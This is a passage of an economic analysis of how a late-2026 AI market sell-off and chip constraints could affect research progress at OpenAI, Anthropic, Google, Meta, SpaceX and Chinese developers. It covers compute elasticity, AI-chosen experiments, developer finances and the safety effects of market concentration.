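| 0.5 | 2 times as much | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 32 times as much | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 266 times as much | 27% | 2% |

While labor is scarce, halving compute reduces research effort by about 30% at any of these elasticities. Once labor is plentiful, the effect depends almost entirely on the elasticity. If compute and labor are complements, even an unlimited number of researchers can at most double the research effort, because they spend most of their time waiting for chips. Researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if the two are substitutes.

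Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and they looked at how far the companies shifted toward compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

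But leading models also grew, so a useful experiment required more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, measuring compute by the number of experiments it could run near the size of a leading model. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

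The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had almost no information about research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. But in Denain and Wu's later figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could badly distort the second result if the true ratio changed. Most economic models of AI seem to assume complements. Tadepalli, for example, uses 0.61 for the elasticity between research tasks, with a range of 0 to 0.83.

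### AI systems that choose experiments

AI systems are already good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight unpublished research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist manipulation. Each participant had 40 hours of computing time on one H100. Participants designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same AI coding agent did everyone's programming so that better programmers would have no advantage.

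The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need 10 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 23 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human one.

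Newer models reach a good answer much sooner. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. However, the quality of their final results has doubled only about every fifteen months throughout both periods.

TasteVal's problems are also tidier than those in frontier research, since they fit on one chip and participants can score an attempt in minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn retested two models on four of the problems with the scoring method hidden. The models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also checked 540 of the AI models' official entries for originality and found none with a truly new component. The human experts didn't produce one either, so this reflects what wins on short problems more than a weakness specific to AI.

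In a side experiment, the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, think much longer between experiments. It searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and decided beforehand when to abandon an experiment. It got about 1.4 times as much out of each hour of chip time, at a 53% higher total cost. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval includes zero improvement, but the result is what one would expect if careful thought can replace some experiments.

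### Whether AI researchers make chips less important

A developer whose experiments became 2.3 times as efficient could lose more than half its experimental compute and still learn as much as before. Offsetting a 30% loss would require a 43% gain in efficiency, and at the recent pace of improvement on TasteVal, models improve that much in about seven weeks.

But the models would also have improved if the developer had kept all its chips, and it would have learned 43% more than it did with the reduced number. Better choices multiply the value of a developer's compute, which helps it keep making progress during a shortage. They don't reduce the loss from the shortage. They also make each chip worth more, because a developer should be willing to pay more for an hour on an H100 if it produces twice as many useful results.

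AI systems that do research also need chips to run. The last column of the elasticity table assumes that labor stays plentiful when compute is halved, which is true of people but not of AI systems. If AI did nearly all the research and a developer lost half its chips, the developer would have half as many AI researchers as well as half the compute for experiments. In the standard formula, its research effort would then fall by half at any elasticity. This dependence is still limited. Work led by AI systems used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The dependence is probably growing fast, since Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month.

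So far, using AI in research seems to make compute more valuable. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, even as their models need less of it for the same work. If better AI were replacing chips, the companies with the best AI would presumably be losing interest in buying them.

This could change if AI research became self-sustaining, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next even when the number of chips stayed the same. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's model, it happens only if AI becomes at least twice as efficient each time cumulative research effort doubles. His central estimate is 2.1 times, so close to the threshold that the explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out compute for experiments,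 and a shortage of it could stop the process even if the AI researchers were excellent.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the evidence on whether compute would be a bottleneck is mixed. It concludes that the gains from automating research have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. If they reached it in 2027, slower hardware growth from 2028 would come too late to prevent the explosion from starting.

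## Which AI developers would be hit and which would gain

The developers that build the best models could get more compute than they planned even if the world gets less. Suppose one of them expected to use 15% of the chips added in 2028. If the world adds 10% fewer chips than expected but that developer's share rises to 20%, it gets a fifth more chips than it expected. Whether this happens depends on which developers can still pay for chips.

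OpenAI and Anthropic have signed for most of the compute under contract. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion. Microsoft and Meta come next with about $71 billion and $65 billion, and everyone else has roughly $30 billion, or 2%. The count omits data centers that companies build for themselves, so it understates how much compute Google, Meta and SpaceX have.

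| Developer | Main sources of money | Signed compute contracts | Contracts as a multiple of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search, advertising and cloud profits | Mostly builds its own | – |
| Meta | Advertising profits and share sales | $65 billion, and builds its own | Under 1 |
| SpaceX | Its listing, satellites, launches and rent from Anthropic | Mostly builds its own | – |
| Anthropic | Model sales and its listing | $672 billion | 10 |
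| OpenAI | Model sales and private investors | $730 billion | 15 |

The multiples for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on their latest annualized revenue, about $67 billion and $50 billion respectively. Some of the contracts run for up to 20 years and both companies expect to grow, so a multiple of 10 is less alarming than it looks. But OpenAI has promised more than Anthropic and has less revenue.

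### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google is in the safest position, because its parent Alphabet could pay for roughly this year's level of construction without outside money. It also designs its own AI chips and supplies them to Anthropic, which is due to receive about 3.5 gigawatts' worth between 2027 and 2031, according to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it would earn money as a supplier and shareholder if Anthropic prospers and face less competition if it struggles.

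Meta also has large profits to fall back on, but it needs investors to buy its new shares, and it cut its spending in 2022 when investors objected.

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and its underwriters later bought extra shares, bringing the total to $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed between May and October to rent up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029. SpaceX's own AI division, SpaceXAI, competes with Anthropic and can't use the chips that SpaceX rents out. If money became scarcer, SpaceX would have more reason to take the rent, and Anthropic would gain computing capacity that SpaceXAI could otherwise have used. But the arrangement may not be secure, because the deal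 SpaceX disclosed in May, worth $1.25 billion a month, allowed either side to leave with 90 days' notice.

### Anthropic after its listing

Two weeks after the November 5 crash, Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing ever by initial proceeds. It sold shares at $83, above its proposed range, and raised $81.3 billion. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, while the main American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On November 24 they closed at $81.91 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). Faisal also reports a separate private sale of $26 billion.

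By December 4, Anthropic's shares were back at $91.88. They rose 11% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% on news of OpenAI's flat revenue. One day is weak evidence, but investors seem to have expected Anthropic to get the business that OpenAI was failing to win.

Estimates of Anthropic's value differ because they count shares differently. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing implies about 18 billion shares, including those the company may have to issue later, for example to staff. When the price touched $75.61 on November 24, the reported market value of just under $1 trillion implied only about 13 billion. On the larger count, Anthropic sold about 5% of its shares in the listing. At half the price, it would have needed to sell about 10% to raise the same amount, so it might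 still have been able to list in a much worse market.

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The listing and the private sale could raise that to up to $238 billion, but the total is probably lower because the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) provides for existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares and keep the proceeds. Even so, Anthropic has far more cash than it needs for its current bills. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute, and its revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

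Most of the money will go to compute, Anthropic's biggest operating expense. The prospectus lists commitments of $542–567 billion. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, probably because he adds the SpaceX deals and $125.2 billion of leases for a new program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the capacity. Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and could put their own needs first in a shortage. But it began signing these leases only around the end of September, so the sites are more likely than most to need permits that a new governor could withhold.

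Anthropic is vulnerable because its bills are fixed but its income could fall. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can leave the main ones if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. A few quarters of weak sales would therefore be a serious problem for Anthropic, whereas it could now easily withstand a few bad weeks for its shares.

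### OpenAI's smaller funding round

OpenAI found it harder to raise money. It originally wanted at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but settled for a round that might reach $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026). It had received about $11 billion by November 6, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the total at $15 billion six days later.

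金融界 links OpenAI's lower fundraising target to the sell-off in AI shares. The election can't have started the shortfall, because Tangermann (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* on November 2 that the company was already falling short. October's falling share prices and OpenAI's own results may have contributed.

OpenAI has enough money to last through 2027, provided investors pay everything they promised and sales don't get much worse. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Closes Record $122 Billion Funding Round at $852 Billion Valuation* reports that the company closed the round earlier this year, and cites internal forecasts that it would burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. The two rounds together come to as much as $142 billion, against $82 billion of expected losses. Revenue is running about $12 billion a year below target, which widens the losses, but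 the funding still covers them.

OpenAI's later commitments are the larger problem. PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) calculated in April that OpenAI had made more than $1.15 trillion in infrastructure commitments. The Oracle contract alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, which is more than OpenAI's current annualized revenue. PitchBook's total is higher than AIStockWire's mostly because it includes chip deals with Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, which may be easier to postpone than a cloud contract. OpenAI has no public filing like Anthropic's, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of this spending it could avoid.

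Oracle said in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded after the company raised $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That should help Oracle build the data centers, but OpenAI still has to pay to use them.

A stock market listing could give OpenAI the money. In September, Sam Altman said the company would not list before 2027 and called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that markets were not the reason, but they might be now. Investors could compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, whose revenue is larger and was growing much faster when it last reported.

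### Smaller laboratories

Smaller laboratories are more exposed than any of these companies. They typically need new investors every year or two, and those investors value private developers partly by comparing them with public ones. A long slump in Anthropic's shares could therefore hurt startups, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) warns. Many smaller laboratories also rent chips from neoclouds. If a neocloud failed, a small tenant would have less influence than Meta over what happened to the chips.

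The failure of smaller developers would have little direct effect on frontier AI, because companies outside the top four hold only about 2% of signed contracts. The indirect effect could be larger, because small laboratories try ideas that big ones ignore, and the two leading developers learn from their published work. A funding shortage may also lead researchers at small laboratories to move to Anthropic or Google, which would speed up the leaders a little.

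### How developers could protect their research

A developer short of chips can protect research by serving its users less. Suppose it uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 for users, then loses 10. It can keep research at 60 by cutting the users' share by a quarter. It could reduce use by raising prices, and if a price increase of a third made people use a quarter less, revenue would stay the same. It could also tighten the limits on free accounts or delay a product that needs a lot of compute.

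Developers were limiting usage and closing products well before the sell-off. OpenAI temporarily limited image generation in March 2025 because so many people were using it, and Anthropic introduced weekly limits for heavy users that August. This year OpenAI closed its Sora video app, although its main aim was to concentrate on business customers.

A developer that is short of money has the opposite problem, because taking chips away from paying customers would protect this month's experiments but lose the income that pays for next year's chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used less than a third of its compute spending to serve users. If the same was true in the second quarter, it earned at least six dollars for every dollar it spent on that compute. A company in OpenAI's position would do better to cut free use and long-term research first, so a financial shock could slow research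 even when there are plenty of chips to rent.

There is little evidence that developers have rationed compute because of the November sell-off. The chips they are using now were paid for or on order long before it. Some evidence suggests they would find it difficult to raise prices. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* cites many accounts of big companies renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers, at the time of year when software sellers usually push for larger ones. Customers who feared a shortage would be trying to secure more.

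### Cheap chips for buyers with cash

When a borrower defaults, its lenders usually want cash quickly, so a buyer can get the chips for less than they are worth. The neocloud in the earlier example, which bought $3 billion of chips, still owes its lenders $926 million after three years. The lenders would recover their whole loan by selling the chips for that amount. If the chips last five years, the neocloud paid $600 million for each year of use, while the buyer would pay $463 million for each of the two years left. The buyer would save 23% per year of use, much less than the drop from $3 billion to $926 million suggests, because the chips have only two years left.

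Leased computing capacity also comes back on the market. Microsoft declined to renew a contract with Oracle and has been turning off the capacity it rented, according to the Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Microsoft decided this in the months before the crash and isn't in distress. Oracle now has chips to offer someone else, and it would probably charge less for them if several neoclouds were also looking for tenants.

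The biggest buyers of computing capacity may gain less from falling prices than expected. If Anthropic has promised to pay $10 billion for some capacity and the market price falls 30%, it still owes $10 billion, while a rival that waited pays $7 billion. Google and perhaps Meta are best placed to benefit because they have plenty of cash and few fixed contracts. Anthropic would save only on what it buys beyond its existing commitments. Prices would not fall this way while chips are scarce, because lenders could then sell any chips they seized at close to full value.

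### Whether Chinese developers would catch up

American limits on construction could narrow the gap between American and Chinese developers, but probably only slightly. If the US lost all the capacity that UBS considers at risk, its compute would arrive about four and a half months late, and its models would probably be delayed by less. Chinese developers would also be delayed, though by less than American ones, because they learn from American models. For example, if American models came two months late and Chinese models one month late, the gap would shrink by a month.

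It is unclear how much Chinese developers depend on American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can cheaply pass on some of its abilities. But Chinese labs also publish original methods that American labs study, so copying can't fully explain their progress.

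Chinese developers' dependence on American chips is clearer. DeepSeek used Nvidia processors to train the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was export bans rather than money. Huawei sells Chinese alternatives, but Chinese factories have struggled to make advanced chips in large numbers.

The sell-off could make it easier for Chinese developers to get Nvidia chips. Nvidia currently assumes in its forecast that it will sell no data center processors to China. If American customers ordered less, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to lobby for permission to sell there. Trump already agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A large relaxation of the export rules would probably help Chinese developers more than a pause in data center construction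 in Texas.

The sell-off is less likely to stop funding for Chinese developers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI with money from their other businesses, and DeepSeek grew with funding from Liang's hedge fund. Z.ai and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January, are more exposed to investors who want to sell AI shares in every market. There is little evidence that any of these companies has cut its plans because of November's falls, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to support them.

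### Moving data centers abroad

Singapore paused approvals of new data centers in 2019 because of their demand for power and land. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing data center markets. But the move took several years, and Johor was close enough for customers in Singapore to use easily. For a developer blocked in Texas, the nearest equivalent to Johor is another American state.

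Some companies had reasons to build overseas before the election. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, and in October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion project in southern India. The Gulf has money, land and energy, which makes it the most obvious place for a large training site. But the US government must approve exports of the best chips, and its approvals in late 2025 covered only a small fraction of what a gigawatt site needs. The region is also exposed to attack. In March 2026, during the Iran war, drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and insurers will take that risk into account for longer than a Texas moratorium lasts.

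Europe is safer but has expensive power and long waits for grid connections. The sell-off also affects Europe financially, since Nscale, the British neocloud that lost Microsoft's business, was one of the companies expected to build there. Asia probably has the best chance of gaining projects that serve users.

### Fewer competitors, and what that would mean for safety

The evidence so far suggests that the shock is concentrating frontier work in fewer companies without slowing the leaders. Investors gave Anthropic a record sum in a month when AI shares fell sharply, but gave OpenAI less than it wanted. Concentration could even make the best models improve faster. If five developers with equal amounts of compute became three and total compute fell by 10%, each remaining developer would have 50% more than before. Under the relationship Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the extra compute would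 lengthen the time horizon of each developer's next model by about 20%, even with no change in methods.

The opposing argument is that companies move fast because their rivals do. A developer with a comfortable lead could test a model for three more months without losing its customers. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2005 that British industries patented more under moderate competition than under very weak or very strong competition. Going from five frontier developers to four would still leave a lot of competition, so this finding gives little reason to expect a slowdown.

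The sell-off has not removed any leading competitor yet. OpenAI has money for at least another year, Google and Meta can fund themselves, and Chinese developers would remain even if an American one failed. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He also finds that Anthropic still won't slow down alone.

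Concentration without a slowdown would help safety work in some ways and hurt it in others. Evaluators would have fewer companies to inspect, and three chief executives could reach an agreement more easily than six. But a mistake at any one company would matter more, and researchers who objected to their employer's behavior would have fewer other places to work.

If competition did ease, the benefit would depend on how the leader used the extra time. Anthropic's owners can't easily force it to hurry, because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. In a speech before the opening bell on the day of the listing, Amodei contrasted paying little attention to safety with being "obsessed with safety", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).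 Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Companies usually try to reassure investors in a prospectus, so its tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a lead. Amodei's speech is weak evidence too.

Anthropic's share price could also affect safety research outside the company. Its founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Separately, staff pledges, company matches and a new fund could provide $156 billion for philanthropy. If 1% of the $156 billion went to AI safety, that would be about $1.6 billion, enough to fund a lot of independent work. But the researchers who received it would depend on the success of a company they might need to criticize.
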